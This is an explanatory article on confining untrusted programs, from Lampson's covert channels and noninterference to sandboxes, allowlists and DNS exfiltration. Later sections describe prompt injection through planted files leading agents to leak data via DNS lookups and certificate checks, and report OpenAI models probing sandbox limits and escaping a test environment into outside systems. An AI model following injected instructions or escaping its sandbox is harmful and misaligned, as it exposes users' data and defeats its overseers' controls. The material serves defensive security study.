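# Confining untrusted programs that process sensitive data and can communicate externally

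## What is the confinement problem?

The confinement problem is the task of running a program on sensitive data while preventing it from passing that data to anyone but its caller. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He had in mind time-shared computers, which ran many people's programs side by side under a common supervisor, the part of the operating system now called the kernel. The problem arises wherever someone needs to use a program they cannot vouch for. AI agents are a recent case. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools it can call, such as mail, search or a code interpreter, and it may well have both private data and a connection to the outside world.

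### The tax program

Suppose a customer obtains a tax program from a vendor she knows nothing about. The program has to read her wages, bank interest and medical deductions and return one number, the amount she owes. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith describes a program of this kind that also sends billing information to its vendor, and asks how the customer can be sure that the bill does not contain her financial data. She is the caller, who supplies the data and wants it kept secret. The vendor may be a receiver, which is anyone outside the confinement who tries to pick up the data. The amount owed and the bill are permitted outputs, the results that the program may send out.

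The usual protection is access control, which determines who may open which files. It can keep the tax program away from the customer's letters and photographs, but the program needs her tax records to do its job, and once it has read them, access control doesn't restrict where it sends them. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) makes the same point about two users: if one may read the other's data, the owner can't control how the reader then distributes it. In a small system, the owner can manage by giving her data only to code she trusts completely. But that code may pass the data on, so she must trust all the code the data might reach, and in a large system that is too much for anyone to check.

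Most access control is also discretionary, meaning that users and the programs acting for them decide who may see their files. The US National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* of 1993 explains why this fails against a dishonest program. The program acts with the customer's authority, so the operating system cannot tell whether she would have approved of the files the program shares or the messages it sends. Monitoring the program's output does not help much either, since, as Smith notes, the program can disguise the information, and detection often comes too late.

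Lampson thought another difference important, the one between a program that harms its caller by giving wrong results and one that harms her by leaking her data. A customer who receives a wrong tax figure can use it as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign that anything has happened.

In 2023 a group of US lawmakers reported that three real tax services, TaxAct, H&R Block and TaxSlayer, had sent customers' data to Meta and Google through pixels, small pieces of tracking code on their web pages. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office summarised the investigation in *In New Report, Senators Warren, Wyden, Lawmakers Reveal Massive, Likely Illegal Breach* (2023). The companies said that the data was anonymous, which the lawmakers disputed. Some customers sued Meta, but in March 2026 a federal judge held that no named plaintiff had standing to bring claims over TaxAct's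 users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Class-Treatment Bid in Tax-Data Collection Suit* (2026). Mondaq's *Court Denies Class Certification In Meta Pixel Case* explains that plaintiffs lacked standing where nothing in the record showed that Meta had collected their own data from a particular company's site. Connecticut's attorney general, who had run his own investigation, obtained a settlement from TaxAct in August 2026. National Law Review's *CT AG Focused on Privacy* (2026) gives the sum as $275,000 and lists rounded income and rounded refunds among the data he alleged the company had disclosed. These cases all concerned ordinary tracking code, with no technical attempt to conceal the transfers.

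### Ways out of confinement

Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, so that no program could leak data while confined, however its author wrote it. A program that works unconfined may get stuck under confinement if it tries to escape. To show how demanding confinement is, Lampson listed seven leaks, two of which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Each uses a channel, which is any means by which one program's actions can affect what another program observes. The examples assume that the tax program runs on a shared machine where the vendor also has an account.

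The program can leak the customer's records in several crude ways. It can keep them in its own memory after it finishes and hand them over when the vendor calls it. It can write them to a permanent file in the vendor's directory, or send them as a message to one of the vendor's processes. It can also write them to a temporary file and give the vendor access to it. The system deletes the file when the program finishes, but a vendor who checks often enough can read it before then. Forbidding temporary files would prevent this leak but cripple legitimate programs.

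The bill is harder to confine because the vendor has to receive it. Lampson estimated that restricting its form reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. That is still useful to a thief, since thirty bits can distinguish a billion possibilities, enough to identify any nine-digit taxpayer number. If the vendor pays for the computer time the program uses, the amount of time can also leak data, so Lampson proposed that the customer pay instead.

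With file locks the program leaks without writing to any file. Some systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. A file that the tax program may read and the vendor may write then behaves like a one-bit variable. Holding it open stands for 1, leaving it closed stands for 0, and the other side learns the value by trying to open the file and noting whether the attempt fails. Three such files are enough to send a stream of bits. One holds the data, and two serve as clocks that keep the programs in step:

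1. The tax program sets the data file to the bit it is sending, then sets the send clock to 1.
2. The vendor's program, which has been waiting for the send clock, reads the data file and sets the receive clock to 1.
3. The tax program finds the receive clock at 1 and puts the send clock back to 0.
4. The vendor's program puts the receive clock back to 0, and the next bit can follow.

Finally, the tax program can leak data through the load it puts on the machine. It can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory from disk. Another of the vendor's programs, running at the same time, can detect the resulting changes in the system's performance. This is a timing channel, in which the information lies in when something happens or how long it takes. Other users' work adds noise, but encodings from information theory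 can still get a message through reliably as long as the tax program has some effect on performance, however small, though the rate may be very low.

### What counts as covert

Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, either immediately or later. He included retained memory, files, messages and file locks in this class. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. He used "covert" only for channels not intended for information transfer at all, and his only example was the program's effect on system load.

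Later authors classified channels differently. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a survey of the forty years after Lampson's note, reports Richard Kemmerer's distinction, under which a channel is overt if it uses data objects such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses things like file locks or a device's busy flag. This makes the file-lock leak covert, which it was not for Lampson. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, recognises two types of covert channel, storage and timing. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, confirms that this became the common usage and adds that misuse of a legitimate channel is now called information hiding. He also jokes that nobody can tell storage and timing channels apart. One channel that works through the movement of a disk's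 arm has been classified as both.

In the wider sense, a covert channel is a means of sending data that nobody designed for communication but that a sender and a receiver use on purpose. What counts as one depends partly on the security policy. The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* favours a definition under which communication between two parties is covert only if the policy forbids them to communicate. A path that is covert under a policy of complete separation may therefore be authorised under a policy that lets messages flow from users with lower clearance to users with higher clearance.

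A side channel, by contrast, is an observable effect that reveals a program's secrets without anyone intending to send them. Crowell and colleagues cite Paul Kocher's demonstration that an observer can recover critical information from a cryptographic routine by measuring how long its operations take. A tax program that did exactly what its vendor promised might have the same weakness if it ran longer for customers with many deductions, and those customers would then need protection from it.

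### Lampson's rules

Lampson assumed that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to preserve anything from one call to the next. Given that, the rule of *total isolation* is enough by itself to confine the program. It forbids the program to call any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson called this rule quite impractical. The file-lock leak shows that even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor would have to be forbidden. The load leak is worse, because input and output, paging and the sharing of processor time all involve the supervisor whether the program asks for it or not.

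His next rule, *transitivity*, relaxes this. A confined program may call another program, but if it does not trust that program, the called program must also be confined. This works because confinement is imposed on a program when it runs, whatever kind of program it is. The tax companies' pages had no such rule and ran the tracking pixels' code from Meta and Google unconfined.

The customer has to trust the supervisor itself, since nothing stands above it to confine it. The hardware and software that must work correctly for the confinement to hold are now called the trusted computing base. The good faith of the supervisor's author is not enough. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI, observes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly. Early in his career, Millen had just finished a mathematical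 proof that an experimental kernel obeyed its access rules when its designer explained that a program handling secrets could still signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota. Even the error messages by which a system denies access to an object can convey information (Millen, 1987).

Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would be enough to block storage channels. If someone tries to write a file that the tax program is reading, the supervisor can give the program a private copy and let the writer proceed, so the writer never learns that anyone had the file open. The main difficulty is identifying every kind of storage the supervisor provides.

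For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which means that the caller must be able to decide everything the confined program sends through them. In the case of the bill, the customer decides what she pays. The vendor can publish a price list from which she works out the charge, and can refuse the job if he disagrees with her figure, an arrangement Lampson compared to a purchase order. The vendor then learns nothing from the bill that she did not choose to put there.

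Masking the load requires help from the supervisor, which Lampson called *enforcement*. The customer specifies how the program may appear to the rest of the machine, and the supervisor makes it conform by slowing it down or generating unnecessary disk accesses. She might specify that every run takes ten minutes and reads the disk a thousand times, whatever her records contain. Lampson conceded that enforcement may use a lot of machine resources. He offered a less demanding alternative for a customer willing to accept some leakage: bounding the capacity of the covert channels, which is the highest rate at which they can carry data reliably. Whether a given bound is good enough depends on the secret. At one bit a minute, the taxpayer number would leak in half an hour, while a long file of scanned receipts would take years.

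These rules protect the caller only if someone has listed every channel and blocked each one. Their logic has held up better than the assumption that such a list can be made. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as a sufficient list for the sake of what he called a plausibility argument.

### How a program becomes hostile

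A program can come to work against its caller in three ways, and precautions that help with one may do nothing for another.

An untrusted program may have been written to steal data. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, an internal paper on the Multics time-sharing system, describes such a "trojan horse" as a program that performs some useful function while concealed code collects information from its users and passes it to the program's author. This is the case Lampson had in mind. Millen explains that using a covert channel in this way takes some effort, because the hidden code must find the sensitive data, encode it and send it slowly to a cooperating program that runs at the same time, all without setting off alarms. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had tried this with malicious intent, but Millen reports that Bob Morris eventually answered "Yes" at a workshop.

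A program with an honest author can also leak data if it has a bug. Suppose the tax program imports bank statements and has a memory error in the code that reads them. An attacker who gets a specially crafted statement into the customer's files can use the error to run his own code inside the program, with all of its permissions. The attacker then becomes the receiver of the leaked data, and the vendor may not know.

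The input may also redirect a program that is neither malicious nor broken in the ordinary sense. In prompt injection, a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction from its user and follows it. If the tax program is an agent, one of the receipts it reads might contain an instruction to mail the customer's records to some address, and the agent might do so even though nobody has altered its code.

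Vetting the vendor guards against a trojan horse, and a software update can repair a memory error, but neither stops the next receipt from carrying another instruction. Lampson aimed to confine an arbitrary program, so a confinement that achieved this would work in all of these cases. It would also work for the pixels, which the companies had installed without fully understanding how much they would send, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. In his note, Lampson assumed that the data a confined program works on comes from its caller. Prompt injection changes this assumption because an agent also reads material that the receiver may have written, so the receiver can tell the program what to look for and where to send it.

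## What would it mean for a program to leak nothing?

A definition of security doesn't need Lampson's list of channels if it states what an outside observer must be unable to notice. A program satisfies *noninterference* if changing its secret inputs never changes what that observer can see, regardless of the channel.

### Two definitions

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the property for systems with several users. They modelled a system as a machine with a state. Users change the state by issuing commands, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let w be any sequence of commands from any mixture of users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of one group, G. Group G does not interfere with a user u if

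out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) for every sequence w,

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the machine has carried out w. In other words, u's screen would look the same if G had never touched the machine.

Lampson's file-lock leak fails this test because the vendor's failed attempt to open the file would have succeeded without the tax program's command. The test detects this leak even if nobody had thought of file locks as a channel, as long as the model of the machine includes the failed attempt among the vendor's outputs.

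Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of such statements. They express the military rule that secrets must not reach people with lower clearance by stating, for each pair of levels, that users at the higher level do not interfere with users at the lower one. Verifying a system means proving that a model of it satisfies the policy.

The machine in this definition always starts from the same state, and secrets enter it through commands. A tax program may start with the secrets already in memory, and for such programs it is easier to compare two starting states. Smith gives the version he formulated with Volpano and Irvine, which sorts the program's variables into public and secret. If the program finishes from any two starting memories that agree on the public variables, the final memories must also agree on them.

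Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, put this in a more general form. Write s ~ t when two starting states have the same public values, C(s) for the behaviour of program C when started in s, and ≈ for two behaviours that the observer cannot tell apart. Then C is secure if, for all s and t,

s ~ t implies C(s) ≈ C(t).

To leak nothing through its bill, the tax program must produce the same bill for any two customers who give the same public details but earn different wages. A single such pair with different bills shows that the program leaks. If the bills always match, even an observer who knows the code, as the vendor does, learns nothing about a customer's wages from the bill, because any wages would have produced the same one.

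### Four short programs

Four small programs show how the three main versions of noninterference differ. Smith gives the plain version, and the other two add things that the observer can notice. In these programs, h is a secret number, l is a public variable, 0 counts as false, and `skip` is a command that does nothing.

| Program | Plain | Termination-sensitive | Timing-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
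| `l := h` | fails | fails | fails |
| `if h then l := 1 else l := 0` | fails | fails | fails |
| `while h do skip` | satisfies | fails | fails |
| `wait h seconds` | satisfies | satisfies | fails |

The first program contains an *explicit flow*, a direct copy of secret data into a public variable. If it runs once with h = 0 and once with h = 1, the final values of l differ.

The second contains an *implicit flow*. The value of h determines which branch runs, and the observer can tell from l which one ran, even though no statement copies h. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a variant in which l starts at 0 and the program sets it to 1 only if h is 1. When h is 0, nothing writes to l, but an observer who finds l still at 0 learns that h is not 1.

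Implicit flows can be hard to spot. One of Smith's examples leaks a secret through error handling, without using an `if` or directly copying the secret. The program loops over thirty bits of the secret and, for each one, writes to an array that has only one slot. If the bit is 0, the position it computes lies outside the array, and the resulting error makes the program skip the next line. If the bit is 1, the next line runs and sets the matching bit of a public variable.

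A program can also satisfy noninterference even if its code looks suspicious. The program `h := 0; l := h` copies a secret variable into a public one, but by then the variable holds only zero. As Sabelfeld and Myers point out, the program is no longer safe if a concurrent thread can put another secret into `h` between the two steps.

### Programs that never finish or finish late

The plain definition compares two runs only if both finish. The third program, `while h do skip`, finishes only when h is 0 and never changes l, so it satisfies the definition. But an observer who can tell whether the program has stopped learns whether h is 0. The termination-sensitive version rules this out by requiring that the two runs either both finish with matching public results or both run forever (Chong 2024, *Language-Based Security*).

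A program that produces output as it runs can leak much more than one bit through the gap in the plain version, as Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. Researchers often described the gap as a tolerable loss of one bit per run. In the paper's example, a program counts up from zero, prints each number on a public channel, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. A cruder program prints the secret straight away and then loops forever. The plain definition counts this program as secure because it never finishes and so has no results to compare.

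Askarov and colleagues therefore defined a version that applies to each output as it appears. The observer may learn something from the arrival of another output, but nothing from its value. For a deterministic program, one that always behaves the same way from the same start, this requires only that any two output sequences the program can produce from the same public input match until the shorter one ends.

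A program that prints the secret violates the condition. The counting program satisfies it, because every run outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and runs differ only in where they stop. Askarov and colleagues noted that three checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, would accept the counting program.

They also proved that this kind of brute-force counting is the best an attacker can do. No program that satisfies their definition can reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits. How much protection this gives depends on the secret. A program that prints a million numbers a second would get through every nine-digit taxpayer number in about seventeen minutes, but it could not get through every 128-bit encryption key in any practical amount of time.

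The fourth program always finishes with the same public result, and only its running time depends on h. Sabelfeld and Myers give a timing-sensitive version that rules it out, in which the two runs must either finish with matching public results after the same number of steps or both run forever. They regard termination as a special case of timing, since in practice nobody can distinguish an endless computation from a very long one. Askarov and colleagues disagree, because a program can leak in the same way by running out of memory and crashing, without an infinite wait. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (2011) reports that published attacks through both timing and termination channels work in practice.

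### Programs with more than one possible result

A program with several threads may produce different results from the same starting state, depending on which thread the system runs first. One way to adapt noninterference to such programs is to require that changing the secret leave the set of possible public results unchanged. This condition is called possibilistic noninterference.

Smith uses an example from McLean to show why this is too weak. Two threads write to the same public variable. One writes the secret, a number from 1 to 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. Every final value is possible whatever the secret is, so the program passes. But if a coin toss decides which thread goes first, the variable ends up holding the secret with probability 101/200 and any other given number with probability 1/200. Someone who watches several runs with the same secret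 will soon notice which number keeps coming up. *Probabilistic noninterference* excludes this program because it also requires that the probabilities of the public results not depend on the secret.

### Why no procedure can decide it

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether the program satisfies noninterference, though such a checker would help the customer most. The proof relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

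1. Suppose that there were such a checker.
2. Take any deterministic program M that reads no input and never touches h. Build a new program P that runs M and then prints h.
3. If M halts, P goes on to print h. Two runs with different values of h print different things, so P is insecure.
4. If M never halts, P never reaches the instruction to print. Nothing that M does depends on h, so all runs of P look the same and P is secure.
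5. The checker's verdict on P would therefore reveal whether M halts. Since M could be any such program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument also covers the termination-sensitive and timing-sensitive versions, because if M runs forever, it does so for every value of h. Sabelfeld and Myers prove the result with a program that runs M inside a branch on h, an approach that needs a slightly different construction for the termination-sensitive version.

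A checker that always gives an answer and never approves a leaky program must therefore reject some secure ones. One of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples sets a public variable l to 1 or 0 depending on a secret h, then sets l to 0 regardless. This program leaks nothing, but a typical type-based checker labels each variable public or secret and examines the code one statement at a time, so it rejects the program for the assignments that depend on h.

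Finding a leak is easier than ruling one out. If a program violates the plain version, a systematic search through pairs of starting states will eventually find two runs that finish with different public results, but if the program is secure, the search may go on forever. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could try every state, but each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states.

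### Why one run is not enough

The customer might run the program under a monitor that stops it just before it leaks, rather than check it in advance. Suppose the secret h is 7. A program that always prints 7 and one that prints h would produce the same output, but only the second leaks. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, so it must either stop the harmless program or let the other one leak.

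A monitor that follows individual instructions can distinguish those two programs, but it fails on implicit flows. If l starts at 0 and h is 0, `if h = 1 then l := 1` and `if h = 1 then skip` both test h and do nothing more. The first is insecure because it would have set l to 1 if h had been 1. To detect this, the monitor would have to examine branches that the program did not take, and the undecidability result means that it cannot do so exactly for every program.

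*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the difficulty in terms of traces. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. Many security rules, such as a ban on writing to the network after reading a file, classify individual traces as acceptable or unacceptable. A monitor can enforce this ban by watching one run, but the ban would also prevent the tax program from sending any bill after reading the customer's records.

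Under noninterference, by contrast, whether a trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one set for each system that the policy allows. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrecy, such as a limit on a service's mean response time over all its runs, where a single slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

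If a deterministic program violates plain noninterference, two finite runs that start with the same public values and end with different ones are enough to show it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term *k-safety* hyperproperty for a condition that k or fewer finite runs can always refute when it is violated, so plain noninterference is 2-safety. The termination-sensitive version is not, because no finite observation can establish that a run will never end. Refuting other policies can take more than two runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into ten shares and needs all ten to rebuild it, ten runs that each print a different share together reveal the secret, although no two of them do.

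### Proving it for a particular program

It may still be possible to prove a given program secure despite the undecidability result. One method is *self-composition*, which Clarkson and Schneider describe and credit to Barthe and colleagues. It turns two runs of a program P into a single run of a larger program, which consists of P followed by a copy, P′. Every variable in the copy is renamed, so that l becomes l′ and h becomes h′. P satisfies plain noninterference if every completed run of the combined program that starts with l = l′ also ends with l = l′, whatever the values of h and h′. Standard proof methods can handle this condition because it is a property of single runs.

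The earlier program sets l to 1 or 0 according to h and then sets l to 0. In the combined program, the first half ends with l = 0 and the second with l′ = 0. These values are equal whatever the secrets were, so self-composition proves the program secure, although the type-based checker rejects it. Without the final assignment, the proof fails, because choosing h = 1 and h′ = 0 leaves l = 1 and l′ = 0. These values are an example of the leak.

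Clarkson and Schneider extended the method to any k-safety hyperproperty. They run k copies side by side, rather than two in sequence, and prove an ordinary safety property of the combination. Someone still has to find the proof, which for a program with a loop usually means finding an invariant, a statement relating the copies that stays true on every pass.

Self-composition can also be used to check designs. Engineers already use the tools for TLA, a formal language for describing systems, to check high-level designs of industrial systems. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* shows how self-composition lets the same tools verify a class of hyperproperties that includes security conditions.

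A secure design does not guarantee a secure implementation. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a design that permits a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which to choose. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies the possibilistic condition. A programmer might then implement it by always printing the secret bit, which the design permits but which leaks the whole secret. If a design satisfies a 2-safety condition, every implementation that follows the design does too, because removing possible runs never creates a new pair of runs that violates the condition.

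### What the observer can see

A proof of noninterference covers only the observations that its model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that everything the system tells its users passes through the output function. They noted that users can presumably get information in other ways outside the system, but did not try to describe them. Sabelfeld and Myers state that a system protects secrets only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe. Their example is a smart card, which draws its electricity from the terminal that reads it. An untrusted terminal can measure how much power the card uses, so a program that is secure in a model without power use may leak on a real card.

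Timing raises a similar problem, because a model must define time. Chong distinguishes three kinds. The first is the number of computational steps, which he considers far removed from reality. The second is clock time, which is hard to predict because it depends on hardware details. The third is the order in which threads on the same machine act, which matters because one thread may learn something from whether another has finished.

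Smith gives a program, adapted from one by Agat, for which the first two kinds of time differ. On each of 100,000 passes, it updates one of two arrays, chosen according to a secret, and then updates the first array. The amount of work appears to be the same either way, but on a Sparc server the program took twice as long when the secret was 0. With any other secret, it used only the first array, which could stay in the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. When the secret was 0, the two arrays kept displacing each other from the cache. A model that counts only steps would not capture this difference, which an observer could measure by timing the program.

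Most research on information flow ignores such outside observations and considers only flows into public variables. Smith defends this partly by arguing that a customer who runs a tax program on her own computer may be able to prevent others from observing it. That defence doesn't apply to Lampson's customer, who shares a machine with the vendor. Lampson's problem of listing every channel then becomes the problem of listing everything an observer can measure.

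### Programs that have to interfere

Some useful programs must violate noninterference to work. A password checker, for example, compares a public guess with a secret password and announces the result. If two runs use the same guess but different stored passwords, only one of which matches, one run lets the user in and the other refuses. The secret has changed a public result, as it must in any correct password checker.

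Encryption violates noninterference too, because changing the secret message changes the ciphertext sent over a public network, even if nobody on the network can decipher it. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives the example of Alice, who releases her data once someone has paid her ten dollars. Noninterference does not distinguish any of these programs from one that prints the password.

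In Goguen and Meseguer's scheme, a policy can forbid one group to interfere with another except through a named set of commands. The tax customer could exempt the command that sends the bill and bar the program from affecting the vendor in any other way. But the policy does not limit what the exempt command may carry, so a program that writes her wages into the bill would comply. The password checker's policy has to permit the answer "wrong password" without permitting the program to send the password itself. That requires *declassification*, a deliberate and authorised release of information derived from secret data, with rules about what the program may release.

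## How much does isolation prevent?

Isolation limits what a program can reach, so nobody has to work out what the program does. A customer doesn't need a proof about her tax program's code if the program can't contact the vendor. But the program needs a machine to run on and has to deliver a result, so she can never cut every connection. Her protection depends on what the program still shares with the outside and on whether the hardware and software that isolate it work correctly.

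### From a process to a disconnected machine

Engineers commonly separate a program from its surroundings in one of five ways.

| Form of isolation | Still shared with the outside | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, processor, memory, disks, network | The kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| Container | Kernel and hardware, plus any files or networks the operator attaches | The kernel and the software that sets up containers |
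| MicroVM | Hypervisor, processor, memory, disks, network card | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the processor |
| Separate machine | The network and services such as storage, login and logging | The network equipment, those services and the machine's firmware |
| Disconnected machine | The building, its power supply, people and the media they carry | Whoever moves data in or out, and the suppliers of the equipment |

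A running program, or process, cannot open a file or use the network without a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A process sandbox filters these requests. It might let the tax program read one folder and block all other access. But the kernel also serves every other program on the machine, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. One exploitable error in an allowed system call can give the program control of the whole machine.

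A container gives a group of processes its own set of files, list of running programs and network connection. The vendor could have an account on the same machine and still share no files with the tax program, which rules out Lampson's file-lock leak. His load leak is still possible, because all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, processor and disks.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor isolates it from everything else on the same hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few virtual devices that most programs need, so it starts in a fraction of a second. An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. In February 2026, for example, Kata Containers, a project that runs containers inside microVMs, warned of a flaw. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla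 de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the flaw let a container's user run code with full privileges inside the microVM but, as far as anyone knew, did not endanger the host machine or other containers.

*Secure Agent Environment*, documentation from Teleport, which sells such systems, recommends running agents in short-lived virtual machines. This comes close to Lampson's assumption that the program is memoryless, since its memory and disk disappear with the machine. The documentation also claims that hardware virtualisation leaves no attack surface on other software in the environment, which is too strong because hypervisors have exploitable flaws too.

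Moving the program to a separate machine removes the leaks that depend on programs sharing a processor. But the machine is still connected to a network, and it probably relies on other machines for storage, login, updates and logs. Each of these services accepts messages from the program's machine and may pass them on.

An air-gapped machine has no cable or radio link to any outside network, so someone has to carry data in and results out. If data must flow continuously in one direction, operators can use a data diode, hardware that physically cannot carry anything the other way. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a talk in which the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan noted that the US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communications. A diode that points outwards lets staff elsewhere read the state of the reactor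 but not send it commands. To keep secrets in, the diode has to point inwards, which also stops the program from sending out its results, such as a tax bill.

None of these arrangements checks what a permitted output contains, so wages hidden in the bill still leak even if the customer copies the bill by hand from a disconnected laptop.

### Default deny and allowlists

Many programs that handle private data need network access. The tax program, for example, may have to fetch this year's rates. Egress is any traffic that leaves the confined environment, including traffic that other services send on the program's behalf. Blocking a list of forbidden destinations does little to stop a vendor who can rent a new server in minutes, so careful operators use *default deny*, which blocks all egress except to destinations on an allowlist.

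Suppose the allowlist contains only a public file-hosting site where the tax authority publishes its rates. If the vendor opens an account there, the tax program can upload the customer's records to it, and the network filter will detect only traffic to an approved site. The allowlist controls which server the program contacts, but not whose account it uses there or what the server does afterwards.

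If a program can contact service A, and A will contact B on receiving a suitable request, the program can get a message to B. An allowlist therefore permits communication with every service reachable through a chain of such requests. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, approving a service that is not confined means trusting it, so the customer has to know what a hostile program could get the service to do.

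According to *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Zuplo, Anthropic similarly came to treat each entry on an agent's allowlist as granting a capability. Permission to reach a server is much broader than permission to read one document there on behalf of one user.

Some security specialists therefore deny actions by default, as well as destinations. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) cites Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who recommend having a policy engine evaluate every tool call an agent makes. They consider this the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It gives finer control than a network filter, but only over calls that pass through the engine. Code run by a tool may open its own connections, so the operator still needs to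 restrict outbound traffic.

### Why a name lookup is a message

A network that blocks every ordinary connection may still let programs look up domain names. Computers contact each other by numeric address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into those addresses. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it passes the query on, ultimately to a server run by or for the domain's owner.

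The owner can therefore learn which name the program looked up. The program can put a message in that name, and the owner can send messages back in the answer. The program never connects to the owner's server, and a filter that blocks only web traffic does not stop the exchange. A name can be up to 253 characters long, more than enough to hold a nine-digit taxpayer number.

Operators often leave DNS lookups open because programs need them to find even the approved services. They can fix this with a resolver that answers queries for approved names and refuses to forward any others.

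In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust published a way to use DNS lookups to get data out of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service in which agents run code. The Hacker News reports that the service's "sandbox" mode permitted these lookups even though it was configured for no network access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes the demonstration, which began with instructions hidden in a data file. The instructions influenced the code an agent wrote to analyse the file, and that code then exchanged messages with the attacker's server. The researchers could list the customer's stored files and extract their contents, including credentials and financial information, while the environment continued to report that network access was disabled.

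The interpreter's read permissions determined how much an attacker could steal this way. Those permissions come from a role, and the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit can include read access to all the file storage in a customer's account. A narrower role would not have stopped the lookups, but it would have left the attacker less data to send.

BeyondTrust had told Amazon about the problem in September 2025. Amazon concluded that the service was working as intended and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. The documentation now says that sandbox mode offers limited external network access and allows DNS lookups. For complete isolation, Amazon recommends VPC mode, which runs the code in a private network that the customer configures. It also advises filtering lookups with a DNS firewall. Customers therefore have to learn that sandbox mode doesn't fully isolate their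 code, then set up the protection themselves.

A properly configured DNS firewall, which is a perimeter control, would have blocked lookups of the attacker's domain. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, therefore drew too broad a conclusion when he told Infosecurity Magazine that the case shows perimeter controls are inadequate for agents that execute code.

Check Point, another security company, found a similar gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to the Finnish site ETN, the environment blocked web traffic but allowed lookups. A single malicious prompt, which an attacker could pass off as a productivity tip, was enough to make ChatGPT send the user's later messages to an outside server. The system treated the environment as isolated, so it showed no warning and required no approval. In one test, a customised version of ChatGPT acting as a doctor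 passed on the patient's personal details and the model's assessment. OpenAI fixed the gap in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

In October 2026 the startup AIR described a leak from Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, through a server on its allowlist. The leak relied on digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. Checking a certificate can involve contacting another server for more information. AIR designed a certificate that caused an approved server to send a request containing data to the attacker's server, according to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. The sandbox itself communicated only with the approved server.

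AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. An operator can close the DNS gap because it controls the resolver its programs use. But it may not control an approved server that belongs to someone else, and a filter at the edge of the sandbox cannot see what that server then sends.

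### Training models offline

AI developers also need to confine models before any customer uses them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. For a model that will work as an agent, these tasks include searching the web and running code. Developers worry more about the model acting on outside systems than about it revealing someone's private data, but a connection that allows one generally allows the other.

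In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. An obscure gap in the sandbox matters more when the model inside keeps looking for a way out. That month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name.

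OpenAI responded by removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges (permissions a system holds all the time), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also redrew its network boundaries, and SecurityWeek reports that controlling a single workload should no longer be enough to reach the internet or the company's internal networks.

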